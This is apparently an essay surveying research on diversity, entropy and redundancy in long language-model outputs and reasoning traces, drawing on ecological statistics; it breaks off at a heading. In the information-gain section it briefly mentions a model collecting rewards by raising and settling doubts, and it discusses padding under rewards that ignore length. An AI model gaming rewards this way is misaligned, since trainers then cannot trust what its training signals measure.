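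| Comparison | Old-growth site | Second-growth site |
|---|---|---|
| Full samples | 112 species in 237 beetles | 140 species in 976 beetles |
| Equal size | 112 species in 237 beetles | 70 species in 237 beetles |
| Equal coverage (65%) | 112 species in 237 beetles | 31 species in 56 beetles |

The old-growth site has 1.6 times as many species as the second-growth site at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage, although the raw counts make the second-growth site look richer.

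Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate from a sample what share of the individuals in a habitat belong to species that nobody has caught. Chao and colleagues give the estimated share belonging to species already caught as 1 − f1/n, where f1 is the number of species caught exactly once and n is the number of individuals caught. A beetle picked at random from the sample has an f1/n chance of being the only one of its species. If the beetles arrived in random order, the same is true of the last one, so f1/n is also roughly the chance that the last beetle was a new species when it arrived, and that the next one will be. At the old-growth site, 84 of the 237 beetles were the only ones of their species, so the chance that the next beetle would be a new species was about 35%. Chao and Jost's refined formula also uses the number of species caught twice, but it makes little difference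 here.

### Steps in a run are not independent draws

The order of beetles in a net has no meaning, but the order of steps in a run can determine whether it is looping. Hill numbers ignore order, so the two invented runs score the same at every q. If the similarities between ideas are the same, the runs also have the same Vendi Score, since reordering the items leaves it unchanged, as Friedman and Dieng prove. Their formula explicitly assumes independent samples.

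The Good-Turing estimate shows how badly this assumption can fail. In each run, six of the eight ideas occur only once, so the estimated chance that step 21 brings a new idea is 6/20, or 30%. This is reasonable for the revisiting run, where three of the last 12 steps, or 25%, brought a new idea. In the looping run, the last 12 steps brought none. The estimate is too high there because it assumes that the final step is typical of the whole run, which it was not.

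More data corrects the error only slowly. While the loop continues, the number of ideas that occur once stays at six, so the estimate falls only because the run gets longer, and it doesn't reach 10% until step 60. Chao and Jost suggest that field biologists stop collecting when coverage reaches a chosen target. With a target of 90%, that rule would let the looping run continue for 52 useless steps.

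Simple changes, such as recalculating the Hill number as the run proceeds, restore some of the lost information. Between step 8 and step 20, D_1 falls from 8.0 to 5.1 in the looping run and rises from 4.5 to 5.1 in the revisiting run.

Rarefaction can also provide a baseline for the accumulation curve. If the 20 steps came in random order, the average number of distinct ideas at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 would be 2.9, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.8. The revisiting run has 3, 5, 6 and 7, close to these averages. The looping run has 4, 8, 8 and 8. Fewer than one random ordering in 2,500 would put all eight ideas in the first eight steps. In ecology, Engel et al. (2021) made a similar comparison across space, using rarefaction to measure how tightly members of the same species cluster.

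A large gap between the curve and its baseline does not prove that a trace is looping. A trace that lists its options at the start and then works through the two best ones would produce the same pattern if someone sorted its steps into broad categories.

### Cutting text into ideas

Using letters for ideas in the invented runs also hides the most difficult decision, which is when to count two steps as the same idea. If a researcher treats every new phrasing as a new idea, a run of 20 differently worded steps has an effective number of 20. If everything about the same problem counts as one idea, the same run has an effective number of 1. Biologists have some disagreements about where one beetle species ends and another begins, but these seldom change the count so much.

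Grouping sentences by the similarity of their embeddings can put contradictory statements in the same group. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" also changes the claim, but the similarity to the original is still 0.805.

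Wright and colleagues therefore group two claims only if each implies the other, which they check with a separate language model. Because this check takes a lot of computation, they run it only between each claim and the six claims with the most similar embeddings. In a trial with 50,000 claims, 98.4% of the matches found among the ten nearest neighbors were among the nearest six.

Another model then rated how much the members of each group had in common. The groups averaged 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for groups formed by embeddings alone. But the stricter rule missed more paraphrases. Of the ungrouped claims that the rating model examined, 13.8% belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% for the embedding method. These errors affect coverage directly, because an ungrouped paraphrase counts as an idea that occurred once.

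Mutual implication works well for facts about the world, but it is a doubtful test for reasoning. The equations 2x = 6 and x = 3 imply each other, so the rule, applied strictly, would count them as one claim, although the second is the solution to the first. The same rule could leave every step in solving an equation uncounted. For a mathematical trace, a researcher would need a definition that distinguishes "follows from" from "says the same as".

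### The diversity of claims in 27 models

Wright and colleagues used their method to check whether language models present a narrower range of information than people could find elsewhere. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between November 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the other 125 were people and events associated with 12 countries.

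For each topic, the researchers filled in the same 200 prompt templates, most of which were ordinary requests, such as asking for an essay. They ran each model with and without retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant passages from web pages to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses. A Llama model split the responses into claims, three sentences at a time, and the grouping method sorted the resulting 70 million claims into types. The researchers then cut the samples for each topic to equal coverage and calculated D_1. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic.

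Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This runs against a common worry that models are becoming more uniform. Every model was still less diverse than the web pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, while the web pages had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the web sample had much lower coverage than the models' samples and the researchers did not reduce the models' samples to the same coverage.

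Adding web passages to the prompt raised a model's score by about 657 from a baseline of 940. Topics related to the United States were among those that gained most, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there. For five of the eight countries they could check, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

Larger models gave less diverse answers. Medium models had a baseline diversity score of 910. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored about 219 points higher, and models with 27 billion or more scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so give more uniform answers to prompts on the same topic, but they did not test this explanation.

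These results depend on how Wright and colleagues defined a type. When they instead averaged the cosine similarity between whole responses, the differences due to model size and web passages disappeared. The rise over time also disappeared, except for changes at Gemma 1 and GPT-5. They argue that embeddings are too coarse to capture differences between individual claims. The examples about Claude Shannon support this, but the comparison also changed the unit from claims to whole responses, so it does not isolate the effect of the grouping rule.

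The study pools many outputs and does not measure repetition within one long output. Suppose a model writes the same essay 200 times, and the essay makes 40 different claims without repeating any. The pooled score is 40. If another model writes 200 essays that each repeat a single claim 40 times, with a different claim in each essay, the pooled score is 200. The instructions for splitting the text also told the Llama model not to repeat statements, which removed some of the repetition within responses before anything was counted.

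Pooling also complicates the estimate of coverage. The 200 responses are independent draws, but the claims within one response are not, since an essay that mentions a battle will probably mention its date. Biologists face a similar problem when they catch animals in traps, which Chao and colleagues treat as a separate case. The traps are the independent samples, so biologists count the traps in which each species occurs. A response is like a trap full of claims, but the coverage formula Wright and colleagues used treats each claim as an independent draw.

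### Diversity and stability

Ecologists also care about diversity because of a long-standing hypothesis that communities with more species are more stable. Estève and colleagues note that there are counterexamples, so the hypothesis is uncertain even in ecology.

A comparable hypothesis about language models is that a run with more distinct ideas is less likely to get stuck, or more likely to recover from a mistake. Species live side by side, so when one declines, another can take over its role automatically. A trace that contains three approaches to a problem still has two left if one fails, but an approach the model has abandoned does nothing until the model returns to it. A closer parallel to an ecosystem is a group of different models whose answers to the same question are combined, so that one model can make up for another's error. Estève and colleagues found several papers in which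 researchers built such groups to improve performance.

The invented runs show that a run can start with diverse ideas and still fall into a loop. After eight steps, the looping run had an effective number of 8.0, the highest possible, but it used only two ideas for the rest of its length. The revisiting run had an effective number of 4.5 at the same point and later added three new ideas. More ideas are also not always better. A factual question may need only one, and a trace that uses six methods for a simple sum has probably gone wrong.

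To test the hypothesis on real runs, a researcher could measure the effective number of ideas in the first part of each run and check whether it predicts loops later. The runs would have to be attempts at the same problem, because a hard problem can lead a model both to try more ideas and to get stuck more often.

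## How predictable the text becomes as it grows

Counting ideas requires someone to decide which steps express the same idea. Measuring predictability avoids that decision, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. The usual measure is the entropy rate, which is the average entropy per token over a stretch of generated text. A high rate means the text could have continued in many ways at most points, and a falling rate means the earlier text increasingly determines what comes next.

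### Between noise and repetition

The page of coin tosses keeps an entropy rate of 1 bit per letter, the highest possible with two letters. When a model copies the same paragraph for the tenth time, the rate is near zero because each next token is almost certain. A sudden fall in entropy can mark the start of such a loop. Ranking texts by entropy rate would therefore put either the coin tosses or the loop above any proof or story, depending on the direction of the ranking.

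To find the right level of entropy, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare the entropy rate of a model's generated text with the same model's log loss on human writing. Log loss is the average surprisal the model gives to the tokens people wrote. If the two match, the model is calibrated. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

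In human-written Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over about 1,000 tokens. Steady loss per token is therefore a reasonable baseline for a single long text.

### Rising and falling entropy within an output

Studies disagree about which way models depart from that baseline. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the entropy of each successive word generated by GPT-2 and by an older kind of network, and found that it drifted upward. Cao and colleagues generated 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens for each combination of model and dataset, and found the same upward drift in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On prose, entropy drifted upward almost as fast in the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, as in the smallest.

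Their explanation is that errors accumulate. In training, the preceding text is always genuine, but during generation it includes the model's own mistakes. A rare token that appeared only once in training can disrupt everything after it. In a simplified version of the problem, the chance of producing such a token is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur exactly once. This is f1/n, which ecologists also use to estimate unseen species. The share shrinks very slowly as the data grows because language has so many rare words. At the theoretical rate for stories, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Rising entropy can therefore be a sign that a text is becoming incoherent.

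Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found the opposite in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens at each point, calculated as the exponential of the entropy rate. In Llama models it usually fell as the output grew. It was two to five times lower in models fine-tuned as assistants than in base models, and at the very start of an output it could be 1.2 in the fine-tuned models compared with 12 in the base models. Inserting unexpected text partway through raised the branching factor again.

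The two groups sampled tokens differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. This removes most of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for derailment. Entropy curves are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampling settings.

### Canopy Entropy

Cheng, Tian and Xu, in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat all the possible outputs for a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished output. Canopy Entropy is the sum of the next-token entropies along a path from root to leaf, averaged over paths and prompts:

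CE* = E[Σ H(Z_t | G_t, X)], summed over t = 1 to N.

Here X is the prompt, G_t is the text so far, Z_t is the next token or the end marker, N is the output's length, and Y is its content. Cheng and colleagues prove that CE* equals H(N, Y | X), the joint entropy of the output's length and content given the prompt. The proof uses the chain rule, under which the uncertainty of a whole sequence is the sum of the uncertainties of its steps, each given the steps before it. The result includes length because the output can stop at any step.

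A small example shows the equality. A model answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. It stops after "Yes" and adds one of four equally likely one-word reasons after "No". The "Yes" path has 1 bit of entropy and each "No" path has 1 + 2 = 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits. One of the five possible outputs has probability 1/2 and the other four have probability 1/8 each, and calculating the entropy directly from these probabilities also gives 2 bits. One bit is uncertainty about length (one word or two) and the other is uncertainty about content once the length is known. The effective number of outputs is 2² = 4.

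The researchers tested base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on math, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each task had 100 prompts, and every model generated 100 outputs per prompt. Outputs ran up to 4,000 tokens, with each token sampled from the 100 most likely. The researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so the results do not cover the much longer traces of reasoning models.

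Fine-tuning lowered the uncertainty per token in all 12 combinations of model and task, but lowered Canopy Entropy in only 10. In Gemma's coding answers, Canopy Entropy fell from 492 to 16.2. Since these figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of programs for a typical prompt fell from about 10^214 to about 11 million. In Gemma's stories, Canopy Entropy rose by 29%, from 692 to 892. The published averages imply that the stories grew from roughly 330 to 1,120 tokens, which more than offset the lower uncertainty per token.

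When lengths vary this much, the result also depends on how it is averaged. Cheng and colleagues imagine a model that is equally likely to write a two-word essay with 100 options for each word or a ten-word essay with two options for each word. If every essay counts equally, the effective number of options per word is about 14. If every word counts equally, it is about 4, because most of the words are in the long essays.

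### Comparing longer and shorter outputs

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether longer outputs have a higher or lower entropy rate than shorter ones. They calculated each output's rate by adding up its next-token entropies and dividing by its length. For each prompt, they correlated this rate with length across the 100 outputs, then averaged the correlations over prompts. A negative average means that longer outputs tended to be more predictable per token.

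| Task | Llama, base → fine-tuned | Qwen, base → fine-tuned | Gemma, base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | −0.26 → −0.29 | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Story writing | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

Eleven of the 12 correlations for the base models are negative, and nine of those for the fine-tuned models are positive. The correlation rose with fine-tuning in every case except Llama's sentence completions, where the small drop was within the margin of error.

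Cheng and colleagues conclude that later tokens become redundant in base models' outputs but stay informative in those of fine-tuned models. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because it compares long outputs with short ones, not the end of an output with its beginning. Suppose a model answers a prompt either with a 10-token remark at 3 bits per token or with a 500-token list at 1 bit per token, and both rates are constant throughout. Length and bits per token are then negatively correlated, yet neither output becomes more predictable as it grows. A separate plot of the running average at each position did show a decline in base models and steadier values in fine-tuned ones. But short outputs drop out of that average as the position increases, so its later points cover only the longer outputs.

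Base models also wrote some short outputs because they misread the task. When asked for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem, base Llama only added another question about it. When the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt, base models often went on to generate more questions and answers. Base Gemma's correlations then rose to 0.51 for math and 0.58 for coding, and only seven of the 12 base values were negative. Fine-tuning still raised the correlation in nine of the 12 cases.

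The number of base models with negative values also fell to seven when the researchers allowed 5,000 candidate tokens instead of 100. This fits the idea that rare tokens push entropy up in long outputs. Fine-tuning still raised 11 of the 12 values, so the evidence for that rise is stronger than the evidence that base models become more predictable in longer outputs.

### From uncertain tokens to different meanings

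A model can be uncertain about wording but not about meaning, as when it gives "big" and "large" similar probabilities. To test how closely the two kinds of uncertainty are related, Cheng and colleagues measured the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the 100 outputs for each prompt. They related it to the entropy rate in a regression that controlled for task, length, prompt and model family.

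In the regression, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy rate raised the log-odds of semantic diversity by 0.688 in base models and by 2.011 in fine-tuned models, 2.9 times as much. Starting from an average distance of 0.2, the same increase would bring a base model to about 0.33 and a fine-tuned model to about 0.65. The ratio was 2.8 with the Vendi Score and ranged from 1.7 to 5.2 across all checks. The lowest ratio came from using a language model instead of embeddings to identify outputs with the same meaning.

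Cheng and colleagues infer that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into different meanings more efficiently than base models do. Alternatively, diversity may rise quickly at low entropy rates and level off at high ones. Fine-tuned models had average branching factors between 1.04 and 3.07, compared with 1.23 to 9.49 for base models, so they would mostly be on the steeper part of such a curve. At the average entropy rate, the regression predicted less diversity for fine-tuned models than for base models. The diversity measured is between separate outputs, so the result does not show that any single output contains more ideas.

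### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure repetition between texts more directly. They join several answers to the same prompt into one long text and use a separate base model to calculate the surprisal of each answer, given all the answers before it. If later answers repeat earlier ones, the surprisal falls. For the k-th answer, r_k, to a prompt p, it is

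a_k = −log₂ θ(r_k | r_1, …, r_(k−1), p),

where θ is the probability assigned by the scoring model. Khoriaty and colleagues divide this by the answer's length in bytes (in English, roughly its number of characters) and average over many random orderings of the answers.

If this were the only measure, random characters would score highest. A second quantity, coherence, therefore measures how plausible each answer is by itself. It is 2 to the power of minus the average surprisal per byte when the scoring model has only the prompt as context. The final score is coherence multiplied by the surprisal of the last answer. The table shows results for sets of ten invented answers, scored by the model Qwen2.5-3B.

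| Type of answers | Surprisal of first (bits per byte) | Surprisal of tenth | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Several coherent kinds | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds, words scrambled | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent mixed | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

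The paraphrases lost 80% of their surprisal and the random characters only 7%. But the final score ranked scrambled text above coherent text and the mixed set above both, which was not the intended order. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve because a single number leaves out too much. In another test, they used sets of 20 short texts about rain in one to ten formats, such as haiku, recipe and code. The total surprisal of the last text rose steadily with the number of formats, from 9.3 to 77.8 bits.

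They also checked the score against sets of five answers by human writers. Each writer produced a varied set by writing five different continuations of a prompt, and a repetitive set by paraphrasing one of those continuations five times. With the best possible cutoff, the score classified 84.6% of the sets correctly on the task where it did best, compared with 89.7% for a method based on sentence embeddings and 74.6% for distinct-n. On a subset built so that distinct-n could not help, the score reached 78.5%, embeddings 85.0% and distinct-n 51.4%. Surprisal can therefore detect paraphrases that word counts miss, though embeddings did better. The researchers chose their formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so these figures may overstate its accuracy.

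After fixing the formula, they applied it to four training stages of OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented model. For each of 150 prompts, they trimmed ten answers from each stage to the same length. The average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after training on example answers, 0.286 after training on preferences and 0.281 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

### Applying it within one long output

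The steps of a trace would replace the separate answers, and they would have to be scored in their actual order instead of in random orderings. Suppose a scoring model assigns 20 bits to the first occurrence of an idea and 2 bits to each later one. Averaged over random orderings, the two invented runs have identical curves. In their actual order, steps 9 to 20 total 24 bits in the looping run and 78 bits in the revisiting run, which has peaks where F, G and H first appear. Without the averaging, a curve for real text would be jagged, because some steps are harder to predict than others wherever they occur.

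The measurement must also control for length. Later parts of any passage are easier to predict because more context precedes them, so the trace would have to be cut into blocks of equal size. Two traces should be compared at the same number of blocks, since surprisal can keep falling as examples accumulate, even when the texts are diverse. The whole trace must fit in the scoring model's context window. Qwen2.5-3B accepts 32,000 tokens, and a repeat of anything outside that window would look new.

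The baseline is the hardest part to change. Khoriaty and colleagues can score each answer with only the prompt as context, but a step such as "so the second one must be 7" makes little sense on its own. One option is to delete a single earlier passage and recalculate the surprisal of a later step. A large increase would show that the passage had made the step predictable, but not that the step repeated it, because a valid deduction also becomes predictable from its premises. For example, "Anna is taller than Carl" would look redundant after the two sentences that imply it.

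### Whose uncertainty the number describes

The main objection to all these measures is that they reflect the scoring model's uncertainty, which may differ from the reader's. If a trace includes the date of the Peace of Westphalia, 1648, a model that has memorized the date will give it a probability near 1, although the reader may not know it. If the trace wrongly gives 1684, the surprisal jumps. In the human-written answers, the clumsy "He scored winner" had a surprisal of 1.78 bits per byte, while the more informative "Joel fired the cook when things went too far downhill" had 0.78. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not capture factual accuracy.

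Khoriaty and colleagues accept that their score depends on the scoring model. Coherent answers ranked above scrambled ones with the older GPT-2 as scorer, but below them with Qwen2.5-3B. They regard this dependence as part of the design and expect better models to detect subtler patterns. But in their one test on the human-written answers, a model with ten times as many parameters did slightly worse on 11 of 12 tasks. They call that comparison preliminary because they ran it before fixing a bug.

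A stronger reply is Finzi and colleagues' argument that information depends on the observer. For example, a good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can predict every digit, but without it, no one with realistic computing power can distinguish the digits from noise. Finzi and colleagues' argument implies that researchers measuring long outputs should choose a scoring model whose knowledge resembles the intended reader's, name it and keep it fixed.

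Epiplexity measures learnable structure, and it is low for both repetitive code and noise. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve of a model trained on the data and the curve's final level. This method suits large datasets better than a single trace, and the structure it measures may be irrelevant to the question.

Surprisal is easier to defend as a measure of repetition than as a measure of new information. A date the model has memorized has low surprisal with or without the earlier text. Comparing the two values therefore avoids counting the first mention as a repeat, but it can hardly detect the second mention, because the surprisal was already low. Repetition makes both errors and true statements more predictable, so telling them apart requires a measure tied to the correct answer.

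## How much of a reasoning trace the answer needs

When a question has a known answer, researchers can directly test whether a stretch of reasoning mattered by removing it and checking whether the model still answers correctly. This test doesn't measure the reasoning's wording, ideas or predictability.

### Cutting a trace short

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* defines redundancy in this way. The researchers take a trace of N steps that led to the correct answer and keep only the first k steps. They add the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the words "The final answer is", and the model fills in the rest. It has no room to reason any further in writing. The critical point, k*, is the smallest k that produces the correct answer, and the redundancy of the trace is

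ρ = 1 − k*/N.

One problem in the study states that log x² has the domain x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. Since x² is positive for every x except 0, a and b are both 0, so a + b = 0. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. The first step worked out the domain, and cutting the trace there still gave the right answer, so k* = 1 and the redundancy ρ = 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. The other 85 steps derived the same result in a dozen ways and discussed whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. At the other extreme, a 45-step conversion between number bases had a k* of 45 and a redundancy of zero.

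The researchers tested four models on 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Each model attempted every problem three times, which produced 2,520 traces. The results include only the 1,880 that ended in the correct answer. As a check, the researchers gave the shortened traces to an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini. R1-Distill-7B in the table is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

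| Model | Benchmark | Average steps | Median k* | Redundancy, own model | Redundancy, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
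| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Redundancy ranges from 61% to 93% when a model reads its own trace and from 31% to 60% when GPT-4o-mini reads it instead. The gap is largest for Qwen3, which the researchers attribute to its familiarity with its own style. The instructions may also explain some of the gap, because GPT-4o-mini was told to rely only on the partial reasoning, while models reading their own traces had no such restriction.

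Harder problems needed more of the trace. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, redundancy fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1, from 94.7% to 84.7% for QwQ, from 93.9% to 82.6% for Qwen3, and from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill. The average critical point was between 1 and 5 steps at the easiest level and between 16 and 32 at the hardest.

The ratio also depends heavily on length. If k* is 1, ρ equals 1 − 1/N, which depends only on the trace's length. On GSM8K, R1-Distill and QwQ needed a similar number of opening steps (1.5 and 1.2 on average), but QwQ's traces were four times as long and its redundancy was 25 points higher.

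### What a critical point of one step means

In six of the eight rows, the median critical point is a single step. The study started k at 1 and never asked a model to answer without a trace, so a model that could have answered immediately would get the same score as one that found the key idea in its first step. The median therefore does not show that the first step contained the solution.

In another of the study's examples, a 141-step trace about seating people around a table, the first step only set up a counting method, yet it was enough for the model to answer correctly. The model must have either done the rest of the calculation without writing it down or remembered the answer. Memory is a real possibility because the problems in both benchmarks have been public since 2021. In either case, a redundancy of 99% reflects what the model can do without writing and is little evidence of whether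 the trace repeats itself. Measuring accuracy at k = 0 would help separate that ability from repetition.

Under this definition, a lucky guess can also inflate the redundancy, because k* is the first cut that gives the right answer, even if later cuts give wrong ones. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and cuts after steps 1 to 10 produce 5, 7, 5, 5, 6, 5, 7, 7, 7 and 7. Then k* is 2 and the redundancy is 80%. But the answer stays right only from step 7 on, and using that step as k* would make the redundancy 30%.

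Leaving out incorrect traces removes many of the longest ones. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 93.3% of cases when its trace was in the third or fourth tenth by length, but in only 44.4% of cases in the longest tenth. Traces in which a model got stuck and never recovered are missing from the results, so the study provides little evidence about loops. The problems are also easy by current standards. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) already described MATH-500 as a benchmark on which the best models scored above 95%. Redundancy fell with difficulty even on these problems, so the figures are a poor guide to problems that take a current model hours.

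The researchers also deleted steps one at a time. Only 0.9% of the deletions on MATH-500 and 4.1% of those on GSM8K changed a right answer to a wrong one. These low rates aren't strong evidence of redundancy, because deleting a step from the middle leaves the end of the trace in place, and the end usually states the answer. In a related test, the last 5% of QwQ's traces was enough to recover the answer every time. By that standard the first 95% would be redundant, although the model could hardly have written the ending without it. Single deletions also fail to detect when two steps state the same vital fact, since deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged but deleting both would not.

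### Do rewards that ignore length favor endless reasoning?

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* uses a theorem about a simplified setting to attribute long traces to rewards that ignore length. In this setting, solving a problem takes K successful advances. At each step the model can try to advance, which works with probability p, or it can idle or stop. The reward is 1 if the model has at least K successes when it stops, however long it took, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and according to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

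According to the proof, any policy with a finite expected length must sometimes stop too early, since all its attempts could fail. A better policy replaces each premature stop with further attempts until there are K successes. This new policy is certain to succeed, so the original was not optimal.

However, the new policy also has a finite expected length. A model that always tries to advance reaches K successes after an average of K/p attempts, or six when K = 3 and p = 0.5, and can then stop. This policy always succeeds, so it is optimal, and the theorem as stated is false. The error is treating the number of attempts as independent of their results.

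The argument does hold for a model that cannot detect whether it has succeeded. Another attempt always raises such a model's chance of success, but the gain soon becomes tiny. With K = 1 and p = 0.5, ten attempts bring the chance of success to 99.9%, and an eleventh adds 0.05 percentage points. The simplified world also excludes harmful steps, whereas real models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

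A reward that ignores length still gives a model no reason to avoid padding, and training experiments support this weaker claim. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, further trained two small DeepSeek models with a penalty for length. Across five math benchmarks, the average trace of the 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank by 64%, from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model's traces shrank by 51%, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra practice, since the training set had 40,000 problems.

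The design of the penalty also matters. An older method that trains models to keep to token budgets shortened the larger model's traces even more, to about 3,260 tokens, but the model's accuracy fell to 59.0%. Li and colleagues penalize a trace only if it is longer than the median correct trace for the same problem, and they put most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least.

### Information gain per step

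To find those steps, Li and colleagues measure how much each one raises the log-probability of the correct answer, much as Zhou and colleagues do with efficacy. They start from a baseline with no reasoning steps, which the cutting experiment lacked. They also calculate a stricter version that gives a step credit only for raising the log-probability above its previous maximum:

Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − highest earlier ℓ).

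Here ℓ_k is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k steps. The table applies both versions to an invented trace with a one-token answer, using natural logarithms.

| | No steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Simple gain | | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Credit under the stricter rule | | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

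Step 3 only recovers what step 2 lost, so it gets no credit. Without this rule, a model could collect rewards by repeatedly raising doubts and settling them. The rule is harsh if step 2 raised a reasonable doubt and step 3 answered it carefully.

In Li and colleagues' data, only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, and longer traces had a smaller share of such steps. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a probability cannot rise above 1. An answer that starts at 0.1 can gain at most 2.3 units of log-probability, so under the stricter rule no more than four steps could each gain over 0.5, however long the trace was. A low share of high-gain steps therefore doesn't prove that the other steps were useless, because small contributions can also be necessary.

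### Growing certain without getting closer

Users do not have the correct answer, so some methods track the model's uncertainty about its own answer and stop the reasoning when that uncertainty is low or no longer falling. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is justified. For each step, it compares how much the entropy of the model's possible answers falls with how much the log-probability of the correct answer rises.

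Their counterexample has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, each with probability 1/2. The model's first step is equally likely to be one of two tokens. The first token moves the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the second moves it to 0.1. In both cases the model becomes more certain, since the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But the expected gain toward the correct answer is

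½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = ½(0.59 − 1.61) = −0.51.

The minus sign comes from the logarithm. Since 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, the average probability of the correct answer doesn't change. But a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is larger on a logarithmic scale than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

An answer's probability can be defined as the chance that the model will eventually give it if it continues. Averaged over all the next steps the model might write, this probability must equal its present value, so its logarithm cannot rise on average. If the steps that increase certainty bring the model closer to the truth on average, the other steps must take it further away on average. This constraint doesn't apply when the model is forced to answer at once, because it may do worse than if it could keep working.

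Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues propose that falling uncertainty is a good sign under the assumption that steps that reduce it move the model toward the correct answer on average. Because testing this at every step would take too much computation, they paused each trace at regular points, had the model finish it 16 times from each point, and recorded the answers. They then calculated the correlation between uncertainty about the answer and the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tended to move toward the correct answer as its uncertainty fell.

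On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. The Qwen base models already had positive correlations on GSM8K, so tuning is not always needed to get one. The correlation also depends on token order. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the partial traces, it fell from 0.80 to 0.02 for a DeepSeek reasoning model.

On harder competition algebra, the correlation was negative for nine of the 16 models. The same DeepSeek model had the most negative correlation, at −0.77. The experiment's 600-token limit may explain this, since Li and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model of the same size and type averaged 3,743 tokens on MATH-500. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues grouped all unreadable answers into one category, so if most attempts hit the limit, the model would have seemed increasingly certain of giving no answer.

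### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

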